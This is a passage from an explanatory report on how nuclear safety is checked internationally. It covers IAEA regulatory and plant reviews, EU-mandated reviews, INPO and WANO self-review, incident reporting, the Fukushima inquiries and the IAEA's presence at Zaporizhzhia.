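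The country then assesses itself. Officials answer questions based on the safety standards, about whether a rule exists and whether anyone applies it, and draw up a plan to fix the weaknesses they find. The self-assessment can take nine months or more. Japan's began in January 2025, according to *原子力規制委員会の取組* (2026), the Nuclear Regulation Authority's yearly account of its work. Each division of the regulator drafted its own answers, and colleagues who knew the IAEA standards well checked them. The regulator sent the material to Vienna on 25 November 2025, two months before the visit. The IAEA can postpone a mission if a country's material is too poor to review.

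The IAEA chooses the team in consultation with the host country. A typical team has 12 to 21 experts, mostly regulators, and none may come from the host country. Japan's team had 18 experts from 17 countries, plus five IAEA staff.

A mission lasts 9 to 15 days. The reviewers read documents, interview officials and watch the regulator at work. They might follow an inspector around a power plant or a hospital to see what the inspector checks, but they do not inspect the site themselves. They prefer to talk to the site's managers without the regulator in the room. The team meets at the end of each day to compare notes, and the host's liaison officer is expected to attend. This helps catch misunderstandings early but also gives the host plenty of time to argue against a finding.

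If a country does not meet an IAEA Safety Requirement, the review team must issue a recommendation. If the country meets the requirements but could do better, the team makes a suggestion. It can also name a good practice that other regulators should consider copying. The team leader must ensure that recommendations to the government are "realistically achievable", which probably excludes some of the more ambitious ones.

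The host country gets a draft report before the team leaves and may correct facts, but the team decides on the findings. The IAEA publishes the final report 90 days after sending it, unless the country has already published it or asks for it to stay restricted. Japan received its report on 6 May 2026, three months after the mission ended. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's web page for the report, *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026), is dated a week later.

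A smaller team should return two to four years later to check progress. Belgium's follow-up in March 2026, for instance, came three years after its main mission (Dalton, 2026, *IAEA Praises Belgium's Commitment To Nuclear And Radiation Safety*). The reviewers can leave a finding open or close it. They can close it before the work is done if they are confident that the country will finish in time. The IAEA recommends a new full mission every ten years.

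### What reviewers found in Japan and Bulgaria

Japan hosted its first IRRS mission in 2007, four years before the Fukushima accident, and another in 2016. After the 2016 mission, Japan gave its inspectors the right to visit nuclear facilities unannounced at any time, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

In 2026 the reviewers praised the regulator's leadership and its transparent decisions. They named one good practice, a meeting at which the regulator and all the nuclear operators review the results of emergency drills. They also wanted the regulator to document its management system better and to match its scrutiny more closely to the risk, especially in licensing.

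The staffing recommendation is probably the most serious in the regulator's account, though the IAEA does not rank its recommendations. A regulator that cannot check an operator's calculations has to take them on trust, even if it is formally independent. The team recommended a plan covering several years to preserve the expertise that the regulator needs for independent decisions. It added that the government could help by giving the regulator more flexibility in hiring and moving people.

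Japan had already identified the licensing problem in its self-assessment. The commissioners discussed reforms twice before the reviewers arrived, and the regulator held its first meeting with operators about the reforms two weeks after the reviewers left. The regulator also decided to start working on other findings before the final report arrived. In March 2026 the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) told the IAEA's Board that improvements had begun. Reviewers often confirm what a regulator already thinks, which can still help the regulator, for example when it asks the finance ministry for more staff.

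A mission is much less likely to uncover something that an operator is hiding. Three weeks before the team arrived in Japan, the power company Chubu Electric disclosed that, in applying to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, it had manipulated data used to work out how strong an earthquake the plant must withstand. The regulator had been examining the applications since 2015 and learned of the problem from a whistleblower in February 2025. It suspended its review and ordered the company to explain. Visiting experts can ask how a regulator verifies data, but in two weeks of interviews they would be very unlikely to notice that a company had manipulated it.

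The final report on Bulgaria's November 2024 mission, which arrived in early 2025, had 15 recommendations and 29 suggestions, according to BTA's *International Atomic Energy Agency Report Confirms Stability of Bulgaria's Regulatory Framework*. The main weaknesses were in emergency preparedness and strategic management. Among the narrower findings, the reviewers wanted an independent assessment of the regulator's own safety culture and thought the health ministry should consider guidelines on when patients with implanted radioactive sources can go home, according to BNRA's *IAEA Mission Says Bulgaria is Committed to a High Level of Nuclear*.

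Lithuania received only 5 recommendations and 8 suggestions, according to VATESI's *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published*. Lithuania has shut down its power reactors, and teams differ in what they examine and how they divide up their findings, so the lower count doesn't show that its regulator is better than Bulgaria's. In its report on Japan's 2016 mission, the IAEA (2016) warned readers not to compare such numbers between countries.

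Some of the most important findings concern matters the regulator cannot change alone. China had 32 operating reactors at its 2016 follow-up mission and 59 when a new team came in July 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*. World Nuclear News' *Chinese regulator must keep up with nuclear expansion, says IAEA* reports that the 2025 team warned that the regulator's resources had to keep pace with this growth. In South Korea, reviewers wanted the law itself to specify who is responsible for safety, according to Asia Business Daily's *IAEA, "South Korea's Nuclear Safety Level is High"*.

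### Reviews of power plants and other facilities

An Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) visits a power plant rather than a regulator. Most of its members work at plants in other countries, and they spend much of their time watching whether operators follow procedures, whether technicians label equipment correctly and whether anyone has left tools or rubbish where they could cause trouble. The IAEA guidelines for these missions define ten core areas, including leadership, maintenance, chemistry and accident management, and state that a mission is "neither a regulatory inspection, nor an audit".

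A team can also visit before a new plant loads its first fuel, or a few years before an old one closes. The follow-up visit is usually about 18 months after the main mission. This is sooner than for an IRRS, because a plant can change its procedures much faster than a parliament can amend a law. The reviewers then judge whether the plant has resolved each issue, is making satisfactory progress on it or is making too little progress.

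The agency offers many more specialised missions:

| Mission | What the team reviews |
|---|---|
| INIR | A country's preparations for its first nuclear power plant |
| SEED | The choice of a site and protection against natural hazards |
| SALTO | Plans to run a plant beyond its original lifetime |
| INSARR | The safety of a research reactor |
| EPREV | Preparations for a radiation emergency |
| ARTEMIS | Radioactive waste, spent fuel and dismantling |
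| ORPAS | The protection of workers from radiation |
| AMRAS | The basic rules and institutions for radiation safety |
| IPPAS | Protection against theft and sabotage (security, not safety) |

These reviews are also voluntary, and the follow-up can be slow. The IAEA says Hungary hosted an emergency preparedness mission in 2016 and its follow-up only in July 2022. When a team returned to Belgium's BR2 research reactor in 2025 after two years, it found that safety had improved but work on the safety analysis and operating limits was unfinished, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Completes Integrated Safety Assessment for Research Reactors Follow-Up Mission in Belgium* (2025).

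### Who invites missions, and what they do with the findings

The IAEA has carried out more than 200 OSART missions since 1982 and well over 100 IRRS missions since 2006, including follow-ups. Hosts usually act on the results. At 35 OSART follow-ups between 2012 and 2018, plants had resolved or were making satisfactory progress on more than 95 percent of the issues, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*.

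That figure is less impressive than it looks, because it combines finished work with work in progress and covers only operators who agreed to a mission and then to a follow-up. It also comes from the agency that runs the service. Most importantly, it measures whether plants did what the reviewers asked, not whether they became much safer.

Britain's record is easier to interpret because the figures separate open findings from closed ones. Its 2019 IRRS mission produced 24 recommendations and 19 suggestions. By the follow-up in January 2024, Britain had closed 19 recommendations (79 percent) and 10 suggestions (53 percent), according to World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds*. The reviewers also made six new findings. About a third of the 2019 findings were still open after more than four years, even though Britain has an experienced regulator, which suggests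 that some were hard to fix.

Some countries invite teams far more often than others. France has hosted roughly one OSART mission a year since the mid-1980s. The United States, which has far more reactors, hosted six between 2000 and 2017. India did not invite one until 2012, three decades after the programme began. Argentina and Brazil have run power reactors for decades but appear not to have had a full IRRS mission in at least the service's first fifteen years. A country that stays away is not necessarily hiding anything; American operators, for example, already receive frequent visits from their regulator and their own industry. But the IAEA cannot send a team uninvited, even to the plant or regulator that worries it most.

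### Where reviews are compulsory

EU states have less choice, because the 2009 nuclear safety directive requires each of them to assess its legal framework and regulator at least every ten years and to invite an international review of both. NucNet's *The Key Role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service* describes the IRRS as the "preferred choice" for these reviews, though the directive does not name it. A separate directive requires a similar review of each country's arrangements for radioactive waste. If an accident calls for emergency measures outside a plant, the state must also invite a review without undue delay.

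EU law requires governments to undergo the review and report the outcome to the European Commission and the other member states, but they don't have to accept its findings or follow its recommendations. The main gain is that a government can no longer avoid review by never asking for a mission.

The joint technical reviews, due at least every six years, are modelled on the "stress tests" after Fukushima, in which European regulators checked each other's assessments of how plants would cope with earthquakes, floods and a loss of power. In a joint review, each country writes a report on its own plants, experts from the other countries question it, and the group publishes findings for each country.

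The review of 2017 and 2018 covered ageing. Heat and radiation make cable insulation brittle, buried pipes corrode out of sight, and neutrons gradually weaken the steel vessel around a reactor core. The reviewers found no major deficiencies in how European power plants manage such problems, but ageing programmes at research reactors were often less systematic. They also wanted operators to inspect buried pipes whenever digging for other reasons exposed them, and to examine the steel of the reactor vessel as well as its welds. Belgian inspectors had found thousands of small flaws in the steel of two vessels in 2012.

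The next topic, in 2023 and 2024, was fire protection. A fire can disable several safety systems at once if their cables run through the same room, so it is a good test of defence in depth. This time the review also covered fuel factories, waste stores and plants being dismantled. In general, power plants were again well protected, while the analysis of fires was less developed at some smaller facilities.

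Comparing one topic across many countries has an advantage over a general mission. If most countries examine their pipes in a certain way and one does not, its regulator has to explain why. The disadvantage is that covering ten topics, at one every six years, would take 60 years.

### How the industry reviews itself

After Three Mile Island, American operators realised that an accident at the worst-run plant could close all the others. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). After Chernobyl, operators around the world followed in May 1989 with the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which now includes practically every company that runs a commercial nuclear power plant.

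INPO reviews each American plant about every two years. WANO aims to review each plant elsewhere every four years, compared with every six before Fukushima. A team of experienced staff from other plants spends about two weeks watching shifts, maintenance and training. OSART missions work in a similar way, and the IAEA coordinates their schedule with WANO so that plants do not receive two teams at once. But the industry teams compare a plant with the best-performing plants rather than with the IAEA standards, and their reports are confidential.

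INPO also grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and WANO introduced its own grades after Fukushima. The IAEA does not grade plants. The heads of the American companies learn each other's INPO grades at a closed annual meeting, where a chief executive whose plant has a bad grade has to face colleagues whose own reactors are at risk if that plant has an accident.

A bad grade also costs money. American operators buy most of their property insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they own jointly. It requires its American members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums. The US regulator requires operators to carry about $1.06 billion of property insurance for each site, if that much is available on reasonable terms. An operator that left INPO could therefore lose its insurance and then have trouble keeping its licence. In other countries,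 insurance is less closely tied to industry inspections, partly because many plants buy it from national pools that send their own engineers to inspect.

There is some evidence that this works. In 1980 a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times because something had gone wrong. By the early 2000s this happened less than once a year. INPO was not solely responsible for the drop, since the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and companies earn more when their plants run reliably. Fewer shutdowns are also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi belonged to WANO, whose reviews at the time barely covered plant design or preparations for a core melt. WANO added both to its reviews after the accident.

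### What confidentiality buys and costs

The case for secrecy, as with the Convention's closed debates, is that people talk more freely. A shift supervisor who expects to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit will probably say that everything is fine. Companies might also refuse to send their best people to write reports that could hurt another company's share price. INPO can give a plant a poor grade, such as a 4, because the grade stays within the industry. If grades were public, companies would have strong reasons to contest each one, and reviewers might start giving every plant a 2.

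The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows both the power and the weakness of private criticism. INPO told its owner for years that the plant was badly managed, and the owner kept promising to improve, but people who lived nearby did not know about the criticism. In March 1987 the US regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the company's board, and within months its two top executives had left. INPO could help force out a company's leaders, but only once the regulator had closed the plant and the problem was public.

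A US federal appeals court protected this arrangement in 1992. An advocacy group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, had asked the regulator for INPO reports it held. The court ruled that the regulator could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish such material. The regulator's inspectors can read INPO's evaluations at the plant, so officials with legal powers have a chance to notice a serious problem that the industry's reviewers missed or tolerated.

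The regulator's access seems to be the most important safeguard. Secrecy towards the public has a real drawback but also a plausible benefit, while keeping the regulator in the dark would be much harder to defend. Publication is also possible, as the IRRS shows, though its reports concern public authorities and contain no grades, so their hosts have less to lose.

### How countries share news of incidents

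Reviews happen every few years, but a fault at one plant may matter to others the next day. The most urgent reporting duty comes from the 1986 notification treaty. If an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and affect another country's safety, the government must immediately tell the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then add details such as the likely cause, the amount released and the weather. The IAEA runs a round-the-clock emergency centre to pass this information on. The treaty also covers military reactors, but it lets each government decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

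The treaty's weak point is that a government decides for itself whether its accident qualifies. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance found in spent fuel. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of a source, and none admitted to one. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak reprocessing plant is located, but Russia denied responsibility. The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were harmless, so Russia could argue that the treaty did not apply even if Mayak was the source. EU states have a stricter rule among themselves. A government that takes measures to protect its own population must tell the others.

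To explain an event to the public, countries use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below:

| Level | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Waste tank explosion at Mayak, 1957 |
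| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura fuel plant, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Corroded reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse, US, 2002 |
| 2 | Incident | Partial loss of backup power at Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| 1 | Anomaly | Minor breach of operating limits |

An event can get a high rating without any radioactive release if it removed enough layers of protection, as at Davis-Besse. Each country rates its own events, and participation is voluntary. Countries are supposed to tell the IAEA about any event at level 2 or above within about a day. Ratings are least reliable early in a serious accident, when people most want them. Japan rated Fukushima at level 4 on 12 March 2011, level 5 on 18 March and level 7 only on 12 April, while the French regulator was already talking of level 6 in the first week.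 Nobody knew at first how much radioactive material had escaped, so Japan did not necessarily mean to mislead anyone, but a government in the middle of an accident has obvious reasons to choose a lower rating.

To learn from an event, engineers need more detail than a number provides. The IAEA's *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations* notes that the Convention on Nuclear Safety obliges countries to have programmes for collecting and analysing operating experience. The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency jointly run the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, a database of events with lessons for others. Each report describes what happened, why, and what the plant changed afterwards. Only regulators, operators and their technical advisers can read the reports, for much the same reason that WANO keeps its reviews confidential, but the two agencies publish a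 summary every few years.

The database receives only about 80 reports a year, or one for every five or six of the world's roughly 440 reactors. American operators alone send their regulator a few hundred event reports a year. Countries should submit only events that can teach others something, so the gap does not prove that anyone is hiding accidents. But some countries send far fewer reports than others with similar numbers of reactors, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Writing a useful report takes an engineer several days and mostly benefits others.

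The clearest evidence of concealment comes from Japan. In June 1999, while the reactor at the Shika plant was shut down with the lid of its vessel off, three control rods slipped out and started a chain reaction that lasted about 15 minutes. The operator hid the event until March 2007. It then emerged that the owner of Fukushima Daiichi had not reported a similar event there in 1978. If it had, the staff at Shika might have known what to guard against. An international database can't help other plants learn from an event that the operator hides from its own regulator.

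Reporting is also useless if nobody acts on it. In 1991 the French operator EDF found a crack in the lid of a reactor vessel at its Bugey plant, at a point where a control rod tube passes through the lid. EDF then began replacing the lids of its reactors. American operators and their regulator knew about the discovery but thought the danger was less urgent. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acidic cooling water had leaked through such a crack and eaten through the thick steel of the lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold back the reactor's pressure.

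## What makes states and operators comply, and where it has failed

Unlike the IAEA, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a nuclear plant to close, but a regulator with that power also has to be willing to use it. In November 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant by the end of the year so that workers could look for cracks. The owner wanted to avoid an early shutdown, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. About three weeks later, workers found a hole in the reactor lid. The plant stayed shut for two years, and its owner paid more than $33 million in penalties.

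### Who can put pressure on governments and operators

Several other bodies can make it costly to neglect safety, though few of them can stop a reactor:

| Lever | Who holds it | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | National regulator | Suspend or revoke it | The regulator may lack independence or staff |
| Infringement proceedings | European Commission and the EU's court | Obtain a judgment and fines against a government | They apply only to EU states |
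| Membership conditions | States already in a political union | Refuse to admit a country | They work only on countries that want to join |
| Loans | Development banks | Refuse to lend, or attach conditions | The borrower may find other money |
| Supply | Exporters of reactors and fuel | Refuse to sell or to continue work | Exporters lose business, perhaps to a rival |
| Reputation | Other governments, neighbours and the press | Criticise in public or in review meetings | The government may not care |

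Licensing is the strongest pressure to comply, because an operator cannot legally run a plant without a licence. Operators also face direct pressure from the industry. For example, INPO's grades affect their insurance premiums. The other pressures fall mostly on governments.

Infringement proceedings are slow. The Commission sends a formal letter, then a detailed opinion, and only then goes to court. In July 2019 the court ruled against Italy for failing to send the Commission its national programme for radioactive waste. It is easy to prove that a document is missing, but it would be much harder to prove that a government had failed to require a "reasonably practicable" improvement to an old reactor. Infringement proceedings therefore probably do more to improve national laws than to improve individual plants.

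Lenders have had mixed results with loan conditions. In 1995 the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development considered a loan to finish Slovakia's Mochovce plant, on condition that Slovakia close two older reactors at Bohunice. Slovakia withdrew its application and finished the plant with other money. In 2001 Ukraine rejected the bank's terms for a loan to complete two reactors, although it later took a smaller loan for safety upgrades.

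The World Bank had no such influence because for decades it refused to finance nuclear power. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidates Series* how he persuaded the bank to lift its ban, after which several regional development banks signed agreements with the agency. These banks could now require, for example, a review of the regulator before they lend. But Russia often offers finance together with its reactors, so a government that dislikes the banks' conditions may still be able to borrow elsewhere.

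Exporters have a similar problem. Russian officials had suggested that Iran would have to join the Convention on Nuclear Safety before Russia finished the Bushehr reactor, but Russia finished it without insisting on this.

Public criticism did not stop Belarus from building a plant at Astravets, about 50 kilometres from the Lithuanian capital. In 2019 the parties to a treaty on cross-border environmental assessment found that Belarus had not properly justified its choice of site. Lithuania banned imports of the plant's electricity. Belarus let European regulators review the plant but still started the first reactor in 2020.

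### Why the Security Council has no role in safety

The IAEA's Board can report a country to the UN Security Council for breaking its safeguards obligations. It did so with North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2006, and the Council later imposed sanctions on both. The Board has no equivalent power over safety, except under the rarely relevant rules for projects the agency itself supplies.

One reason is that the UN Security Council deals with threats to international peace. A government that diverts uranium to a secret bomb programme poses such a threat, while one that tolerates a badly run reactor usually endangers its own citizens first. A simpler, legal reason is that a referral needs a breach, but the safety standards bind few countries, and nobody has the job of ruling on breaches of the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

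A power of referral might not achieve much today. At the Council on Foreign Relations event, Daniel Poneman, a former US deputy energy secretary, pointed out that the Security Council had not passed a new sanctions resolution on such matters since 2017. Grossi agreed that the old consensus was gone and did not expect it to return for a long time.

### How the EU got eight reactors closed

Outside pressure on reactor safety has worked best where a country wanted to join the European Union. In the 1990s the EU's members decided that three applicant countries had to close eight Soviet-designed reactors. Two were Chernobyl-type reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania, and six were early water-cooled models in Slovakia and Bulgaria. None had full containment, and the EU believed no upgrade at reasonable cost would make them safe enough. It let Slovakia and Bulgaria keep their newer Soviet-designed reactors,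 with improvements.

All three governments resisted at first, because the reactors were cheap to run and had years of life left. In the autumn of 1999 each agreed to close some or all of them, shortly before EU leaders decided which countries could start membership negotiations. The governments agreed to the remaining closure dates during those negotiations, and the accession treaties made closure a legal duty.

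| Country | Reactors | Joined the EU | Closed at the end of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Ignalina 1 and 2 | May 2004 | 2004 and 2009 |
| Slovakia | Bohunice V1, two units | May 2004 | 2006 and 2008 |
| Bulgaria | Kozloduy 1 to 4 | January 2007 | 2002 (two units) and 2006 (two units) |

The EU also gave the three countries financial support, which its auditors put at €3.8 billion up to 2020, or nearly €500 million per reactor. Most of it was for dismantling the plants, but some went to other energy projects. The auditors estimated that dismantling would cost at least €5.7 billion in total, and about twice that with the permanent disposal of the spent fuel. The EU has since committed more money, most of it to Lithuania.

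Lithuania gave up the most, because Ignalina produced around 70 percent of its electricity in 2009 and the country had to import most of what it used after the closure. In a referendum in October 2008, almost nine in ten voters wanted to keep the plant open longer, but turnout was too low for the result to count. Lithuania closed the second reactor on schedule. Workers moved the last spent fuel out of the reactor buildings in April 2022. VATESI's *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) reports that at that year's review meeting, the country presented itself for the first time as having no nuclear installations under the treaty.

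In January 2009, after Slovakia had joined the EU, a dispute between Russia and Ukraine cut off its gas. The government announced that it would restart the Bohunice reactor it had closed days earlier, and the Commission warned that this would break the accession treaty. Gas deliveries resumed while the reactor was still shut, so it is hard to know whether the government would have restarted it.

Armenia shows how much the prospect of EU membership mattered. Its Metsamor plant has a reactor of similar age and design to those at Bohunice and Kozloduy, in an area with severe earthquakes. The EU offered €100 million towards closing the reactor, but Armenia was not a candidate and had little to replace the electricity. The reactor was still running two decades later.

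Bulgarians had the best grounds for complaint. Their operator had spent heavily on upgrades at Kozloduy 3 and 4, and in 2002 an IAEA team found that these had greatly improved safety. Both reactors still had to close, and did so hours before Bulgaria joined the EU. The EU's defenders could reply that the upgrades did not add a full containment, and that an exception for Bulgaria would have led Lithuania and Slovakia to demand the same. But the EU asked more of applicants than of its own members, which had no binding EU rules on reactor safety until 2009. A condition of membership can force a very expensive decision, but seems much less suited to taking account of new technical evidence once politicians have agreed on a date.

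### What the 2007 review of Japan found and missed

Japan faced no such outside pressure and was reviewed only at its own invitation. In June 2007, ten experts from nine countries, led by the head of the French regulator, spent six days examining how Japan regulated its nuclear power plants. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) lists 10 recommendations, 18 suggestions and 17 good practices.

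The regulator at the time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the economy ministry and was formally attached to the ministry's energy agency, which promoted nuclear power. The economy minister signed the reactor licences. Many of NISA's officials had joined the ministry after university and could expect to move between its departments about every three years. The report describes all of this but concludes that NISA was "effectively independent" of the energy agency, as the IAEA standards required. It suggests only that the law could make this clearer.

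The reviewers were more critical of NISA's inspections. The law let inspectors work only at set times, and anything more depended on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. The reviewers recommended letting inspectors visit at any time, talk to anyone and ask for any document. They also wanted NISA to have clearer power to close a badly managed plant, because the existing rules mainly covered faulty equipment.

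The team saw that Japan had no legal requirements for severe accidents, meaning those worse than its plants were designed to withstand. The authorities had set none because they considered the plants safe enough already, and operators prepared for such accidents voluntarily. In its report, the team only suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach.

The team encouraged more mutual trust between NISA and operators. It had the impression that NISA overruled operators instead of listening to them. But five years later, a parliamentary inquiry into the Fukushima accident concluded that the industry had captured the regulator. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the inquiry held 900 hours of hearings. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a regulator can be fussy about paperwork and small components while giving way on improvements that would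 cost billions of yen.

The mission did not examine tsunamis or emergency planning. Japan had asked for a review of its power plant regulation that excluded radiation protection, and the two sides agreed on twelve topics for policy discussions, ranging from ageing equipment to internal communication. The topics did not include the natural hazards at particular sites. The reviewers visited one plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Less than three weeks later, an earthquake shook it harder than its designers had allowed for.

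NISA already had reason to worry about flooding, because in 2006 a study group of regulators and operators had concluded that Fukushima Daiichi could lose all its power if a tsunami rose above the plant's ground level. The reviewers might have learned of this if they had chosen flooding as a topic. They did notice that events abroad had usually led to no action in Japan, and recommended that NISA make operators learn from those events. That was good advice, because floods had disabled equipment at a French plant in 1999 and an Indian one in 2004.

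### What the Fukushima inquiries found

The Fukushima Daiichi plant stood about ten metres above the sea, and its owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had most recently prepared it for a tsunami of about six metres. In a new analysis done between 2007 and 2009, a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off the coast produced waves of around 15 metres, according to a news account of the IAEA's 2015 accident report republished by ICSF, a fishing-community support organisation. The wave that hit the plant in March 2011 was about that high.

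TEPCO did not act on the result, International Business Times reports. It asked an engineering society to study the method further, and it told NISA about the 15-metre figure only four days before the accident. The company had some reason for doubt, because experts disagreed about whether such an earthquake could happen there. But while they argued, it could have protected the backup generators and electrical equipment from water for far less than the cost of a sea wall.

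In its 2015 report, the IAEA also criticises attitudes. According to *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was ‘Simply Unthinkable’, Says IAEA Fukushima Report* (Dalton, 2015), the operators assumed that their plants were too safe for an accident of this size, and the regulators did not challenge them. The 2007 review team had heard and recorded a similar assumption about severe accidents, and in 2015 the agency blamed this thinking for contributing to the disaster.

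The mission approved an arrangement that the IAEA's own standards were supposed to prevent, and nothing happened when Japan ignored the mission's findings. These criticisms are more damaging than its failure to predict a tsunami, which would be unfair to expect of a six-day review of a regulator. Japan hosted no follow-up mission before the accident. According to Claims Journal's *More Room for Improvement in Japan Nuclear Safety* (2016), a Japanese regulator who helped the 2016 team said that Japan had never acted on the 2007 finding about inspections.

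### How Japan rebuilt its regulator

In September 2012 Japan abolished NISA and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, with five commissioners whom the prime minister appoints with parliament's consent. The authority is attached to the environment ministry, which does not promote nuclear power. The law restricts officials' return to ministries that promote nuclear power, to discourage them from favouring the industry.

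The authority issued new requirements for both existing and new plants in July 2013. Operators had to prepare for core-melt accidents and larger tsunamis, and every reactor had to pass a review before it could restart. Of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident, 14 were running again by the end of 2024, while operators had decided to scrap many of the others. In November 2024 the authority rejected a restart application for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under the Tsuruga 2 reactor.

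The next review team came in January 2016. The IAEA (2016) reported that the new regulator had shown independence and transparency but needed more technical competence. The rules on inspections had changed less. Philippe Jamet, who led the team, told reporters that inspectors "should be allowed to go where they want" at any time. He had heard much the same finding in 2007, when he closed the first mission for the IAEA.

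Japan then changed the law, and World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan* reports that a follow-up team in 2020 found stronger inspections, an improvement that had taken almost 13 years. The same recommendation had little effect on the old regulator but a substantial effect on its successor, so the accident and the change of regulator probably mattered more than the wording of the advice.

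### The plan for random reviews

In June 2011 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, told ministers in Vienna that every country with nuclear power should agree in advance to let the agency review any of its plants. The agency would then review about one in ten plants over three years, chosen at random. In the speech, published by the IAEA, Amano argued that the possibility of a review would give every operator an extra incentive to improve. No treaty would need to change, because each government would consent beforehand.

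With about 440 reactors in the world, the agency would have reviewed around 15 a year, compared with the five or six missions a year its operational safety teams had averaged until then. But if it had drawn a new random tenth every three years, about a third of reactors would still not have been reviewed after 30 years (0.9 to the power of 10 is about 0.35).

Random selection would have been most useful for reaching plants whose owners never invite reviewers. Without it, a government can offer its best plant, as Amano implicitly recognised in his proposal. But the reviewers would still have had no power to order changes, so a badly run plant would mainly have risked embarrassment. Amano tried to increase that pressure by asking that all member states receive the reports and that teams return to check on progress.

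CHEManager's *UN Atom Chief Yukiya Amano Urges Nuclear Safety Inspections, Tests* correctly predicted resistance from countries worried about outside involvement. Germany, Canada and several others wanted a stronger plan, but the United States, China and India were among those that stressed national responsibility. The action plan that the General Conference endorsed on 22 September encouraged countries to host reviews voluntarily. It asked each country with nuclear plants to invite at least one operational safety mission within three years, starting with older plants. The host would choose the plant, and the agency could publish the results only with the host's consent.

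Amano called the plan a "rallying point" in a statement published by the IAEA (2011). The plan set a clear expectation, which gave governments that already favoured reviews an argument at home. But for countries that preferred to avoid them, little had changed since before Fukushima. The same preference for voluntary commitments shaped the Vienna Declaration four years later.

### Zaporizhzhia and the limits of presence

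All these levers depend on a government controlling its own plants. In March 2022, Russian forces seized Ukraine's six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe. Ukraine's state company Energoatom still holds the Ukrainian licence, but a company set up by Russia's Rosatom runs the site. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) says that Ukraine's regulator cannot exercise effective control there, and rejects Russia's attempt to report on the plant as its own.

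In June 2023 the Ukrainian regulator ordered the last reactor still in hot shutdown to cool down fully. A colder reactor is safer because its operators have more time to respond if cooling fails. The Russian management wanted steam for use on the site and kept at least one reactor hot until April 2024. The regulator had the legal power to close the reactor but could not enforce its order because Russian soldiers controlled the plant.

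The IAEA's standards said little about how to protect an operating plant in the middle of a battle. In March 2022 Grossi condensed their main requirements into seven conditions, known as the seven pillars:

1. Nobody should damage the reactors, fuel pools or waste stores.
2. All safety and security equipment should work at all times.
3. Staff should be able to do their jobs and make decisions without undue pressure.
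4. Every site should have a secure power supply from the grid.
5. Supplies and transport should reach the site without interruption.
6. Radiation monitoring and emergency arrangements should work.
7. The plant should have reliable communication with the regulator and others.

The pillars gave everyone a simple way to describe what was going wrong, but they did not oblige either army to do anything. The Board of Governors passed three resolutions in 2022 that called on Russia to stop its actions at Ukraine's nuclear sites, but Russia stayed. Russia can veto any Security Council resolution ordering it to leave.

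Grossi therefore negotiated directly with both governments to send his own staff. He did not ask the Board for approval first, because he expected to wait forever for an answer. On 1 September 2022 he crossed the front line with a team and left some of its members at the plant. By April 2026 the agency had replaced the team there about 35 times. Grossi told the Council on Foreign Relations that the agency was the first international organisation to work independently in occupied territory.

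Grossi also tried to create an exclusion zone around the plant, but military negotiators objected that it would restrict their movements. He switched to rules about conduct, chiefly that nobody should fire at the plant or use it as a base for attacks. Neither side would sign a joint document, and a Security Council resolution was out of reach, so in May 2023 he announced the rules to the Council himself, after making sure that neither side would object.

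The team's presence seems to have made large artillery attacks less attractive, because observers would report them within hours, but it did not end the danger. Heavy shelling hit the site in November 2022, more than two months after the team arrived, and drones have struck it since. Grossi said at one point in the interview that the shelling stopped once his staff were there, and at another that it continued until he negotiated further. He was also campaigning to become UN Secretary-General, so he had reason to emphasise his successes.

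The team's clearest benefit is reliable information. Each side routinely blames the other for attacks (Reuters, *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link*, 2026), and without observers, other governments would have only these competing accounts. The team's information is still incomplete, because the plant's managers have at times kept it out of some areas and the agency generally avoids saying who fired.

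The local ceasefires have had a more direct effect on safety. Fighting keeps cutting the power lines that the plant needs for cooling. Crews will not repair a line under fire, so the agency persuades both armies to stop fighting around the damaged stretch while IAEA staff watch the work. Grossi had arranged five ceasefires by late April 2026, and there were four more by early December.

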